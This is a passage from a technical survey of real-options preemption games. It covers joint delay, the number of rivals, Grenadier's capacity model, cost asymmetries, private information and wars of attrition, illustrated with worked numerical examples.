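The usual argument for expecting joint delay is that both firms earn more from it. Fudenberg and Tirole argue that an equilibrium that is better for everyone than all the others is the most reasonable one to expect. Steg likewise calls equilibria that improve on the race more plausible. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues follow the same convention but describe it as a common assumption in this literature. None of this explains how the firms come to expect each other to wait.

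A better argument is that a firm loses nothing by planning to wait, even if its rival plans to race. At Y = 4 in the upgrade example, each firm is worth 29.7 if both plan to wait until Y reaches 24.63, and 23.7 if either plans to invest at the preemption point. A firm that waits while its rival races becomes the follower, and at the preemption point following is worth as much as leading. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues set out this comparison in general form. Huisman and colleagues also cite a proof by Thijssen that joint delay is risk dominant, which roughly means it is the better choice for a firm with no idea which equilibrium its rival will follow.

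This argument is weaker once demand has passed the preemption point, because following is then worth less than leading. At Y = 12, leading is worth 95.4. Holding back is worth 100.1 if the rival does the same, but only 76.9 if the rival takes the lead a moment later. A firm should therefore lead if it thinks the chance of the rival doing so is more than one in five. The firm also needs an accurate estimate of the rival's profits, since joint delay fails if a leader would earn just 6 percent more than the example assumes.

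Firms that have watched demand rise from a low level have some reason to trust each other to wait. A rival that intended to race would have invested when demand reached 6.99, so if it has not invested by the time demand reaches 12, it is probably waiting too. If the upgrade becomes available only when demand is already at 12, neither firm has this evidence about the other.

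## How the number of rivals and the size of each step matter

Adding a third firm does not always make a race start earlier. In the running example, a single producer in the new market earns 0.75Y and two producers earn 0.5Y each. If a third firm also produces, the same price formula gives each firm 0.25Y. The last firm to enter waits until it would earn 6.16 a year, at Y = 24.63. The sole owner and the follower in the earlier examples waited for the same revenue.

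Once one firm has entered the market, the other two race to be second, because the loser must wait a long time to enter. Their race brings the second investment forward to Y = 8.50, so the first firm has the market to itself only briefly, and leading is worth less than it is against a single rival.

| Firms that can enter | First investment at Y = | Second | Third | Each firm's value as a share of the sole owner's option |
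|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.21 | – | – | 100% |
| 2 | 6.26 | 12.32 | – | 39% |
| 3 | 7.94 | 8.50 | 24.63 | 8% |

Adding a third firm delays the first investment from 6.26 to 7.94, yet the three firms together keep only 24 percent of the sole owner's option value, compared with 78 percent for two firms. Part of this loss would occur without a race, since three producers together earn no more than one but pay the sunk cost three times. Still, the date of the first investment is a poor guide to how much value rivalry has destroyed.

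Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Bouis, Huisman and Kort found the same order. With three firms, the first investment comes later than with two but earlier than under a monopoly. If the third firm can expect less revenue, it enters later, the second enters earlier, and the first enters later. Bouis, Huisman and Kort call this the accordion effect.

### Why rivals may invest at the same moment

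If the race for second place is intense enough, the first and second investments happen at the same time. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) showed this in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, using a model without uncertainty in which the cost of investing falls over time.

A small change to the running example produces such a cluster. If two producers earned 0.52Y each instead of 0.5Y, the race for second place would bring the second investment forward to Y = 8.09. Below Y = 8.21, even a firm sure of having the market to itself would rather wait, so no firm would invest before 8.09 just to be alone for a while. Two firms would therefore enter together at 8.09.

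In one of Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's examples, a lone investor earns 440 a year and three investors earn 150 each. If two investors earn 300 each, the first two firms invest together, but if they earn 240 each, the firms invest at separate times. The threshold is about 280. More than two firms can also invest together. In an example with five firms, raising the profit of each of three investors from 300 to 316 makes the first three firms invest at once.

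These clusters do not come from firms investing at the same time by mistake, because Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, like Smets, rule that out with a coin toss. The clusters also form even though the firms in the model neither learn from each other nor benefit from each other's presence, so researchers cannot treat simultaneous investment as proof of either effect.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler extend rent equalization beyond two firms by assuming that a firm's revenue before it invests does not depend on what the others have done. In their model, all firms earn the same, however many there are.

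### Many firms adding capacity in small steps

So far each firm has made one large investment. Grenadier studied the opposite case in a 2002 article. In this model, n identical firms can add capacity at any time, in amounts as small as they like, at a constant cost per unit. The price is

P = Y × Q^(−1/γ)

where Q is the industry's total capacity and γ is the price elasticity of demand. If the price falls by 1 percent, buyers take about γ percent more. Whenever the price reaches a trigger, the firms build just enough to stop it from rising further, so the trigger is also a price ceiling.

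A firm that builds one more unit earns the price P on it, but also pushes down the price of the units it already owns. Adding 1 percent to the industry's capacity lowers the price by 1/γ percent, and a firm with market share s bears that share of the loss. The extra unit therefore brings the firm only P × (1 − s/γ). The firm should build when this amount reaches the level at which a project with no such side effect would be worth starting. Paulsen (2012), in *Essays in Equilibrium Finance*, gives the resulting trigger, which for a cost of I per unit is

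P = γ/(γ − s) × β/(β − 1) × (r − µ) × I

With the growth, volatility, discount rate and cost of the running example, everything after the first factor comes to 6.16. This is the competitive trigger, at which a firm too small to affect the price would build. With n equal firms, s is 1/n and the first factor becomes nγ/(nγ − 1). For γ = 1.5:

| Number of firms | Multiple of the competitive trigger | Price at which firms build | Value of a new unit that costs 100 |
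|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18.47 | 300 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9.24 | 150 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 6.60 | 107 |
| Very many | 1 | 6.16 | 100 |

The last column accounts for the price ceiling but not the builder's losses on its other units. With ten firms, a new unit is worth only 7 percent more than it costs. Grenadier concluded that competition drastically erodes the value of waiting and leads firms to invest very near the point of zero NPV.

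### Why competitive firms still wait

Zero NPV at a price of 6.16 may seem inconsistent with the running example, where a firm broke even at a revenue of 3.5 and a revenue of 6.16 was worth 176.

Those figures assume that revenue can grow without limit. In a competitive industry, the price never rises above 6.16, because firms build whenever it reaches that level. With that ceiling, a unit built at 6.16 is worth exactly 100, and a firm gains nothing from being able to postpone building. If all firms built at 3.5 instead, the ceiling would be 3.5 and each unit would be worth only 57.

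Suppose one small firm builds at 3.5 while the others wait for 6.16. Its unit is worth 79.5, so it loses 20.5. A sole owner's option to wait was also worth 20.5 at break-even, and the two amounts are equal at every price up to 6.16. A sole owner waits until that price because investing earlier would use up a valuable option. A competitive firm has no such option, but it waits until the same price because later entry will cap its revenue.

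John Leahy showed in 1993 that a competitive firm can ignore all future entry and still choose the right moment to invest. Such a firm overestimates its revenue, but it also wrongly believes that it holds a valuable option to wait, and the two errors cancel out. *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis, 2010) extends the argument to firms that each make one large investment. If rivals will enter later on a schedule that the firm cannot influence, their entry reduces the firm's profit by the same amount whichever earlier date it chooses, so this loss should not affect its choice.

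Volatility still delays investment under competition. Doubling it to 0.2 raises the competitive trigger from 6.16 to 8.42, compared with 5 when there is no uncertainty. Paulsen explains that this is consistent with zero profits because more volatile demand makes very low prices more likely. Firms can then break even only if prices can also go higher, so they build later.

### Losing the value of waiting is not the same as investing too early

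Perfect competition and a race for a patent on the whole market both leave a firm with no option value. But in the patent race, the first firm invests when its revenue is only 3.5, because it wins the entire market, including all future growth. A competitive firm that builds early gets one more unit of capacity and no claim on the next one.

Whether investment comes too early also depends on whose interests count. A monopolist in Grenadier's market would wait until the price reached 18.47, so competitive firms build far too early for their own joint profit. But their timing is right for society because, according to Paulsen, it maximizes what buyers gain minus the cost of investment.

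| Market | Value of waiting to each firm | Timing for the firms' joint profit | Timing for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent on the whole market | None | Too early | Depends on what buyers gain |
| Two firms, one investment each, new market | Partly lost | First investment too early | Depends on what buyers gain |
| A few firms, small steps, Grenadier's trigger | Partly lost | Too early | Too late |
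| Very many firms, small steps | None | Too early | Right |

The third row assumes that efficient investment happens at the competitive trigger. A few large firms wait for a higher price than that, so more competition would bring their investment closer to the efficient date.

The result is different when investments are large. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) studies firms that enter a market one by one and then compete by choosing how much to produce. Raising the number of potential entrants above two does not bring the first entry forward, and every entry after the first comes earlier than is best for society. Evidence that competition has eliminated option values therefore does not show that an industry invests too soon.

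### What changes when firms can react

Grenadier's result has a weakness that matters most when there are few firms. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, pointed out that the firms use open-loop strategies, which here respond to demand but not to what rivals build. If one firm builds more than expected and the price falls, the others keep to their original plans, even at a loss. Nothing in the model makes this commitment credible, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

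Open-loop strategies are reasonable if firms cannot see what their rivals do, or see it too late. They are also a good approximation when there are many small firms. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by Fudenberg and Levine that the outcomes of the two kinds of strategy converge as the number of players grows. The outcomes differ greatly when there are only two or three firms and they can watch each other.

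Suppose two such firms both plan to build at Grenadier's two-firm trigger of 9.24. A new unit costs 100 and is worth 150, and each firm holds back only to protect the price of its existing capacity. But if one firm is about to build, the price will fall anyway, so the other would do better to build that unit itself. The lower price then leads the first firm to postpone its investment, and the second takes over growth that its rival had planned.

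Back and Paulsen prove, for a market with linear demand, that a firm gains by jumping to a slightly larger market share in this way and keeping it. The jump reduces the value of the industry's future growth, but the firm gets a larger share of what remains. The only trigger they found that leaves no gain from such a jump is the competitive one, and this holds even with two firms. If one firm always builds enough to keep the price at 6.16, the other can at best break even, so it may as well follow the same rule. Correcting Grenadier's strategies therefore seemed to strengthen the result, since two firms were enough to eliminate all the value of waiting.

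There were two reasons for doubt. First, Back and Paulsen said they did not know how to define the game in general when firms can react continuously to each other, and they expected it to have other equilibria. Second, in the equilibrium they found, a firm that never invested would earn as much as one that followed the rule, and would earn more if its rival turned out less aggressive.

Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, soon found other equilibria for two firms. In one group, the smaller firm invests just enough to stop the larger one from taking its future growth. The least profitable of these is the competitive equilibrium, and the most profitable gives the same prices as Grenadier's model, although the firms do react to each other. In another equilibrium, the two firms share a monopoly's profits. This requires each firm to answer any deviation instantly, which is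 possible only if each can see exactly what the other builds.

Steg's *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) defines the game, again for two firms, in a way that avoids Back and Paulsen's difficulty. The outcome depends on what the firms' investment triggers respond to. If both firms build whenever the price reaches a fixed level, the only equilibrium is the competitive one, in which every investment has zero NPV. This is because new capacity would be profitable at any higher fixed price, and each firm would rather build all of it than leave it to the other.

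The firms can escape this trap if their triggers also depend on how much capacity each of them owns. Steg's rule sets the price at which both build at

P = p* + c/q

where p* is the competitive trigger, q is the capacity of the larger firm and c is a constant that measures how patient the firms are. Suppose each firm starts with 10 units in the example above. The highest value of c that Steg's theorem allows makes them build first at 9.24, the same price as in Grenadier's model. When each has 20 units, the trigger is down to 7.70, and at 40 units it is 6.93.

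A firm that builds ahead of its rival becomes the larger one and so lowers the price at which both will build from then on. That lower price applies to all of the firm's capacity, which is enough to deter it from building ahead. If the firms start with different capacities, the smaller one invests until it catches up, and then they grow together. Neither needs to remember which firm built ahead, because the current capacities contain all the information they use.

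Lower values of c, down to zero, also give equilibria, and at zero the option value disappears. Steg finds the zero-profit outcome much less reasonable than the others because firms there invest only out of indifference. Steg reissued the paper in 2025 with the same conclusions. Novy-Marx takes no position on which equilibrium firms will reach. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether two firms that can see each other's capacity will keep a substantial part of the value of waiting or lose all of it.

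### Opportunities that rivals cannot take

In all these models, any firm can build the next unit of capacity, but some opportunities belong to one firm. For example, only the owner of an old building can replace it with a larger one. A neighbor who builds first may lower rents but cannot take away the owner's option to build.

Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Novy-Marx with a very large number of such firms. To expand, a firm has to give up the revenue from its existing asset, and the cost of the new asset rises more than proportionally with its size. Firms of different sizes therefore have different opportunity costs and reach their investment triggers at different times. The smallest firm always invests next. Each firm multiplies its capacity by the same factor when it invests, so the differences between firms persist and they never all invest at once.

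No single price is right for every firm, so competition does not push them all to invest at a common break-even point. Novy-Marx uses this model to dispute Grenadier's claim that option values shrink as the number of firms grows. On this view, only the extra profit that firms earn from having few competitors shrinks in Grenadier's model. The trigger formula supports this reading, because the number of firms affects only the factor γ/(γ − s), which reflects a firm's power over the price. The factor β/(β − 1), which reflects irreversibility and uncertainty, is the same for a monopolist as for a competitive industry.

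## When one rival is ahead, and when nobody knows who is

Most of these models assume identical rivals that know everything about each other, but a real competitor may borrow more cheaply than its rival or already own equipment that suits the new technology. Suppose that in the new market of the running example, firm A can still enter for 100 but firm B must pay 110. The higher cost makes leading less attractive to B and raises its preemption point from 6.26 to 7.26. A only has to invest before B would, so it can wait until demand reaches 7.26. At that point, leading is worth 32.7 to A and following is worth 19.7 to B, so competition no longer equalizes their rents.

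If B's cost is 118 or more, A can wait until 8.21, just as it would without a rival. A needs a larger cost advantage when the second entrant gets less. If the first entrant receives a patent on the whole market, B will invest as soon as its revenue covers its cost. A can then wait until 8.21 only if B's cost is at least 176.

### How a cost advantage can start a race

When two firms already earn revenue, a small cost advantage for one can leave both worse off. *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly* (Pawlina and Kort, 2004) models two firms that can each upgrade a product once. B's upgrade costs κ times as much as A's. In the main example, A's upgrade costs 100, and each firm earns 0.5Y before either upgrades. A firm that upgrades alone earns 1.33Y while its rival drops to 0.25Y, and each earns Y once both have upgraded. Growth, volatility and the discount rate are the same as in the running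 example.

Two critical values of κ divide the outcomes. Below the lower one, κ\*\*, the firms delay jointly. Between the two they race, and above the higher one, κ\*, B never wants to lead, so A upgrades whenever it likes. The formulas are

κ\* = [(a^β − 1) / (β(a − 1))]^(1/(β − 1))

κ\*\* = c × [β(b − 1) / (b^β − 1)]^(1/(β − 1))

Here a is the difference between the leader's and the laggard's revenue divided by the laggard's gain from catching up, which is 1.08/0.75 = 1.44 in the example. The ratio b is the gain from upgrading alone divided by each firm's gain from upgrading together, or 0.83/0.5 = 1.66. The ratio c is the laggard's gain from catching up divided by each firm's gain from upgrading together, or 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. With β = 2.317, κ\*\* is about 1.12 and κ\* is about 1.22. If the second formula gives a number below 1, even identical firms cannot delay jointly.

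The following table applies the model at a current demand of Y = 4.

| B's cost (A's is 100) | Outcome | First upgrade at Y = | Second upgrade at Y = | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Joint delay | 12.32 | 12.32 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 110 | Joint delay | 12.32 | 12.32 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| 115 | Race | 5.62 | 9.44 | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| 120 | Race | 6.26 | 9.85 | 62.8 | 52.6 |
| 125 | A chooses freely | 7.42 | 10.26 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
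| 140 | A chooses freely | 7.42 | 11.50 | 65.9 | 53.7 |

A higher cost makes B slower to follow, so if A breaks away from joint delay, it has the better product to itself for longer. Once B's cost passes 112, breaking away is worth more to A than waiting. A would then like to upgrade at 7.42, but B would rather lead at that point than follow, so the firms race and A has to upgrade earlier, at B's preemption point of 5.37. When joint delay breaks down, A's value falls from 62.8 to 58.4 and B's from 61.8 to 50.1, so both would be better off if A could promise not to break away.

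As B's cost rises further, B becomes less eager to lead, so A waits longer before upgrading and B keeps its old revenue of 0.5Y for longer. When B's cost goes up from 115 to 120, this benefit outweighs the extra cost, and B's value rises from 50.8 to 52.6. Once B's cost passes 122, A no longer has to fear preemption, and any further increase only hurts B.

Having a lower cost than a rival can be worth more to a firm than the money it saves. Suppose two firms would each have to pay 120 for an upgrade, and a government auctions a subsidy that lowers one firm's cost to 100. Pawlina and Kort calculate that the subsidy has a present value of 7.1, but that a firm would bid up to 10.2 for it. The firm would pay the extra 3.1 to be the one that can credibly lead. They also find that subsidizing only one firm can be good policy if the upgrade is cheap compared with what customers gain from it, because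 the race that follows brings customers the better product sooner.

The critical gaps depend heavily on the leader's revenue. If a firm that upgrades alone earns 1.5Y instead of 1.33Y, joint delay is impossible and the firms race unless B's cost is at least 134. At 2Y, that threshold rises to 168. Higher volatility narrows the range in which the firms race, but doubling it in the main example moves neither critical gap by more than 0.01.

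Even below κ\*, A may be able to choose freely. In the new market at the start of this section, κ\* is 1.25, but A can choose freely at 1.18 because it wants to invest before B would be ready to lead. Steg finds another exception in the upgrade model. When B's cost is between about 121 and 122, B would gain from leading only in a narrow band of demand below 7.42. B can do better by letting demand pass through that band, because it keeps its old revenue until A upgrades. The race is still possible, so the better outcome depends on the firms somehow coming to expect it.

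### When a small lead is enough

In some patent races, a lead of any size ends the contest. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows this for two firms that pay a constant cost per year to search for the same discovery. A firm's hazard rate of success rises with the time it has spent searching. The patent would repay one firm's research, but if both kept going until one succeeded, each would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other, and a firm that stops cannot re-enter.

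The late starter gives up immediately. The expected profit from continuing research is lowest at the start and rises with experience, so the early starter is the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against an active rival. After that it will never quit. The late starter would still expect a loss then and would have to leave, so it does better to spend nothing on getting that far. It gives up even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the early starter's.

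A small cost advantage did not have this effect when the first entrant got a patent on the whole market. That contest was also winner-take-all, but B could take the lead at any moment by paying its cost, whereas a late starter in this race cannot buy the experience it lacks.

The late starter has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, that is, overtake it in expected progress. Fudenberg and colleagues examine two ways this could happen. In one, research has two stages, and the less experienced firm can get ahead through luck in the first stage. Depending on the costs and chances of success, that firm may give up at the start, try for a limited time or stay in the race.

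In the second, each firm sees its rival's progress only with a delay. The patent goes to the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival did only afterward. The outcome depends on the gap:

| Gap between the firms | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both take two steps if the end is near enough | – |
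| One step | Sometimes takes one step, sometimes two | Sometimes gives up, sometimes takes two steps |
| Two steps or more | Takes one step at a time | Gives up |

Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 4, and two steps in the same period cost 12 in total. The leader has three steps left and its rival has four. In the model's solution, the rival gives up with 91 percent probability. The leader still takes two steps at once with 68 percent probability, because if it took only one, the rival could draw level by taking two unseen.

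If the leader is two steps ahead, a rival that sprints will still be one step behind, so the leader can use the cheaper pace. It could not safely stand still, because the rival could then catch up within one period. A leader can therefore slow down if a rival could not close the gap before the leader noticed and responded. The faster the firms learn about each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to slow down. If they can see each other's progress without delay, any lead is enough, as in the first model.

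### When costs are secret

A firm often does not know whether it is ahead. *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999) studies firms that know their own investment cost but only the probability distribution of their rival's. The first to invest gets the whole market, which Lambrecht and Perraudin compare with Wal-Mart's early expansion into towns too small for a second discount store.

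A firm's best trigger is the level of demand at which its revenue reaches

(β + h)/(β + h − 1) × (r − µ) × I

The new term, h, measures the risk of preemption. It is a hazard rate per unit of demand growth rather than per unit of time, so while demand rises by 1 percent, the rival invests with a probability of about h percent. When h = 0, the formula gives the sole owner's trigger. As h becomes very large, the trigger falls toward break-even.

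If costs follow a Pareto distribution, h is the same at every level of demand. It is higher when the possible costs are closer together. When h is 1.5, about a third of possible rivals have costs more than twice the lowest possible cost. When h is 24, nine in ten have costs within 10 percent of the lowest. The next table applies the formula to the running example, for a firm with a cost of 100 that would earn 0.75Y. Its last column gives the value of investing at the trigger if the firm wins, as a share of the value of the sole owner's option.

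| Fear of preemption, h | Trigger Y | Value to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rival) | 8.21 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 6.32 | 86% |
| 6 | 5.30 | 50% |
| 24 | 4.85 | 18% |
| Rival known to have the same cost | 4.67 | 0% |

Secrecy lets some of the option value survive, because neither firm can be sure that its rival is about to invest.

Secrecy about costs delays investment when the firms' actual costs are close, but hastens the stronger firm's investment when its cost is much lower than its rival's. In the row with h = 6, the firm invests at 5.30 without knowing its rival's cost. If it knew that cost was 105, it would have to invest at 4.90, just before the rival broke even. If it knew the cost was 150, it could safely wait until 7.00.

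Extra rivals weaken the protection because their hazard rates add up. Four rivals with h = 6 have the same effect on the trigger as one with h = 24.

Each time demand reaches a new high and the rival has still not invested, the firm can rule out more of the low costs its rival might have. This raises the firm's value, but if h is constant it does not change the firm's trigger, because the rival is still just as likely to invest at the next rise in demand. If costs have a known upper limit, however, a firm whose own cost is close to that limit knows its rival must invest soon, so it gives up almost all of its option value.

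Another reason Lambrecht and Perraudin introduce secrecy is that models with full information don't explain why firms fail to make a deal instead of racing. If firms knew each other's costs and were about to destroy a valuable option by racing, they should be able to agree not to and share the gains.

### When progress is secret

A rival's research normally improves over time, though its cost may stay the same for years. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that each pay a running cost to keep working on an innovation. Improvements arrive at random times and have random sizes, and each firm sees only its own. The game ends when either firm applies for a patent. Patenting first always pays more than being second, but a firm that waits may have a better innovation to patent.

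In the calculated equilibria, a firm patents once the value of its innovation passes a threshold that falls over time. If a rival has gone a long time without patenting, that is less reassuring than it was with fixed costs, because the rival may have made progress and be close to the threshold. As time passes, each firm fears preemption more and becomes more willing to settle for a modest innovation.

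Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under some technical conditions, secrecy makes firms wait longer on average before patenting. If firms could see each other's progress, each would try to patent just before the other, which would push them toward patenting innovations of little value. When progress is hidden, a firm doesn't know when its rival is close, so it can't time its patent this way. They suggest that leaks can have the opposite effect, pushing firms to patent smaller advances, and that this might help explain why patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s.

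If each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation, the firms still patent earlier than a team that shared its information and profits. Secrecy benefits these firms by bringing their timing closer to the team's, but anyone waiting to learn from the published patent has to wait longer. Stronger patent rights can lengthen this wait further, because they raise the value of a future, better innovation as well as the current one. When research is costly compared with development, the effect on the future innovation can outweigh the effect on the current one.

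### A rival that may be absent or unable to lead

A firm may not know whether it has a rival. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012), two possible competitors enter the game at random, secret times. A firm learns that the other exists only when the other moves, which ends the game.

As time passes without a move, a rival has had more time to appear, but one that appeared early would probably have acted by now. These effects push competitive pressure in opposite directions, and Bobtcheff and Mariotti find that it does not simply rise or fall over time. They also find that private information reduces rent dissipation, because a firm that is unsure whether anyone will preempt it has less reason to give up the value of waiting.

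Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, shows how much delay even a small doubt about a rival can produce. He starts from Fudenberg and Tirole's model, in which the cost of adoption falls over time, and takes a case where two firms that know everything about each other would race. He then supposes that each firm is either an innovator, which can adopt first, or an imitator, which can adopt only after its rival has. Each firm knows its own type but not the other's.

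Suppose firm A is expected to adopt at the preemption point if it is an innovator. If A doesn't adopt then, B concludes that A is an imitator and poses no threat. B, if it is an innovator, can then wait until leading is most profitable. But A would gain from this delay, so an innovating A would do better to pretend to be an imitator, which rules out the original race.

In equilibrium, innovators wait for a period, then each adopts at a random time. The longer a firm goes without adopting, the more its rival suspects that it is an imitator. Any innovator adopts by the date when the payoff to leading is highest.

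Hendricks gives a simple approximation for the length of the initial wait. Let T be the time between the preemption point and the leader's best date, and let q be the probability that a rival is an imitator. The firms certainly wait for

T × q^s

where s is the rate at which the advantage of leading over following grows, divided by the rate at which the value of leading grows.

| Probability that the rival is an imitator | Wait if s = 0.25 | Wait if s = 0.5 |
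|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% of T | 32% of T |
| 1% | 32% of T | 10% of T |
| 0.1% | 18% of T | 3% of T |

Secrecy delays adoption here because an innovator can wait while its rival thinks it might be harmless. With s = 0.25, a doubt of 1 percent makes both firms wait for almost a third of the available time. The wait shrinks to zero as the doubt disappears, so Hendricks's result is consistent with Fudenberg and Tirole's race between firms that are certain about each other, but it shows that the race depends on a degree of certainty that competitors may rarely have.

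## When it pays to let the rival go first

In all the races so far, firms want to lead once demand is high enough. But leading can also help the rival. An oil company that drills first shows its neighbors whether there is oil, and the first firm in a new market makes mistakes that the next one can avoid. If following is worth more than leading, each firm would like the other to go first. Economists call this a war of attrition. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) traces the idea to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who in 1974 analyzed two animals fighting over the same prey. Each wants the other to give up, and both lose more the longer they fight.

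### How fast each firm gives in

Suppose two firms could both invest profitably today, but the second to invest will gain 50 more than the first. Each year of waiting costs each firm 5 in lost profit. If firm A were certain to invest soon, B would wait for it. If A were certain never to go first, B would invest at once. Two identical firms that behave alike must therefore keep each other guessing. Each invests at random, at a hazard rate h that leaves the other indifferent between investing now and waiting a little longer. Over a short time dt, waiting costs a firm 5 × dt and gives it a chance of h × dt that the rival invests, which is worth 50. The cost and the expected gain balance when

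h × 50 = 5

so each firm invests at a rate of 10 percent a year. In general, the rate is the yearly cost of waiting divided by the gain from being second. A larger gain makes both firms slower to invest.

At these rates, it takes five years on average until one of the firms invests. Ignoring discounting, this wait costs each firm 25. Each has an even chance of investing second and earning the extra 50, so its expected gain is also 25. The gain and the loss cancel, and neither firm expects to do better than if it had invested on the first day.

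The firms would avoid this loss if both knew B would never go first, because A would then invest immediately. This is also an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. But Thijssen and colleagues see no reason to expect identical firms to settle on which one lets the other go first.

### When the second entrant pays less

*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) adds uncertain demand. In its model, the second entrant pays at most half as much as the first because it can learn from the first's experience.

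In the new market of the running example, suppose the first entrant still pays 100 but the second pays only 50. The second is then willing to enter at any demand level above 6.16. A firm that leads above that level gets company at once and earns 0.5Y from the start, so it does not want to lead until 0.5Y is worth 176, at Y = 12.32. Above 12.32, each firm invests at the rate

h = (0.5Y − 5)/50

The numerator is the cost of waiting a year, which is the revenue the firm gives up minus the 5 percent interest it saves on 100. The denominator is what the firm saves by going second. Each firm's rate is 2.3 percent a year at Y = 12.32 and 10 percent at Y = 20.

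Dai and colleagues' own example produces similarly long delays. In it, a lone firm's revenue halves when the second firm enters, so neither firm will lead until demand is twice the sole owner's trigger. When demand is just above that level, the chance that either firm enters is 3.6 percent within a year and 15.4 percent within four years. Even at about ten times that level, there is a 16 percent chance that neither firm has entered after a year. Before demand reaches the sole owner's trigger, the two firms together are worth 38.5 percent less than a single firm with the market to itself.

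A smaller saving can instead make both firms better off. The next table varies the second entrant's cost in the running example and keeps the first entrant's at 100.

| Second entrant's cost | Outcome | First investment at Y = | Second investment at Y = | Value of both firms at Y = 6.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Race | 6.26 | 12.32 | 31.7 |
| 88 | Neither | 8.21 | 10.83 | 37.6 |
| 50 | War of attrition | At random, above 12.32 | Immediately after the first | 31.7 |

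With a cost of 88, leading and following are worth the same at the sole owner's trigger of 8.21, and following is worth more at every other level. One firm can therefore wait for the best moment to lead without fear of preemption, and the other gains nothing by making it wait longer. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) state in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* that, in general, an industry is worth most when its firms have no reason to race or to delay. They also find that a war of attrition is more likely when demand is more uncertain.

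The last row has the same total as the first, although the second project now costs half as much. The firms lose the entire saving by waiting for each other.

The two firms wait for a different reason than a sole owner would. A single owner of both projects, paying 100 for the first and 50 for the second, would build at 8.21 and 12.32, and the projects would be worth 48.5 at Y = 6.26. It would wait until 8.21 because demand might disappoint. That risk stops justifying delay well before 12.32, and by then the two firms hold back only because each hopes to save 50 by letting the other go first. If one of them could commit never to go first, the other would invest at 12.32, and their total value would rise from 31.7 to 42.2. This is still less than 48.5, because the leader ignores what its entry is worth to the follower and so enters too late.

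### When the second entrant sees the result

A follower may also gain information. Thijssen and colleagues give the example of two soccer scouts who watch the same player and are deciding whether to offer a contract. Each match is a signal of how good the player is, but players have lucky and unlucky days. Once one club has signed the player, the other can see how the signing works out.

In the model, a project is either good or bad, and both firms assign the same probability p that it is good. Public signals arrive at random times, and each is correct with a fixed probability greater than one half. When one firm invests, both immediately learn whether the project is good. If it is, the follower invests too, although the leader keeps a larger share of the market. If it is bad, the leader loses its sunk cost I and the follower loses nothing.

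Let U_L and U_F be what the leader and follower earn from a good project, before subtracting the cost. The expected advantage of leading over following is then

p × (U_L − U_F) − (1 − p) × I

The first term is the leader's extra revenue if the project is good. The second is the loss that the follower avoids if it is bad, which is the value of the free information. As good signals raise p, the first term grows and the second shrinks, until leading becomes better at

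p = I/(U_L − U_F + I)

This is the model's preemption point, stated as a belief instead of a level of demand.

Whether the firms race or hold back depends on how this belief compares with the belief at which a firm would invest if it had to go first. If a firm that had to lead would still want more signals at the preemption point, the firms race. If it would be ready to invest before then, they enter a war of attrition, because each firm wants an investment made but prefers that the other make it.

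In one of Thijssen and colleagues' examples, the project costs 2, and a good one earns the leader 13.3 and the follower 13. Signals about whether the project is good arrive twice a year on average and are right 70 percent of the time. The firms start out believing there is a 50 percent chance that the project is good. A firm that had to lead would invest once that belief reached 51 percent, but leading is better than following only when the belief is above 87 percent.

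| Good signals minus bad signals | Belief that the project is good | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both wait for more signals |
| 1 | 70% | Each invests with probability 45% |
| 2 | 84% | Each invests with probability 76% |
| 3 | 93% | Both invest at once |

After the first good signal, there is a 30 percent chance that neither firm invests. If the next signal is bad, the belief returns to 50 percent and both firms lose interest for the time being. If enough good signals arrive instead, the war of attrition ends and both firms rush to invest. In this example, each firm would then rather invest alongside its rival than wait to see the result, since two firms that invest together each earn 13.2 from a good project. With other numbers, the war of attrition turns into an ordinary race, in which one firm leads and the other waits for the result.

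If the leader earned 15 or more from a good project instead of 13.3, the firms would race from the start. More frequent or more reliable public signals also favor a race, because the follower would soon learn from them more of what it could learn by watching the leader. Thijssen and colleagues simulated the total benefit to firms and customers when firms race. Two competing firms produced a larger benefit than a monopolist when signals were scarce and unreliable, but a smaller one when signals were frequent and reliable, partly because the racing firms then gave up more information by not waiting.

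*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) describes a model from Hoppe's 2000 article that adds to Fudenberg and Tirole's race a chance that the technology will turn out to be worthless. The first adoption reveals whether it works. Above a critical probability of success, the firms race and earn the same. Below it, the leader adopts at the date that is best for it, and the follower earns more than the leader because it has seen the result. A slight fall in the probability from just above the critical level to just below it makes both firms better off because it ends the race.

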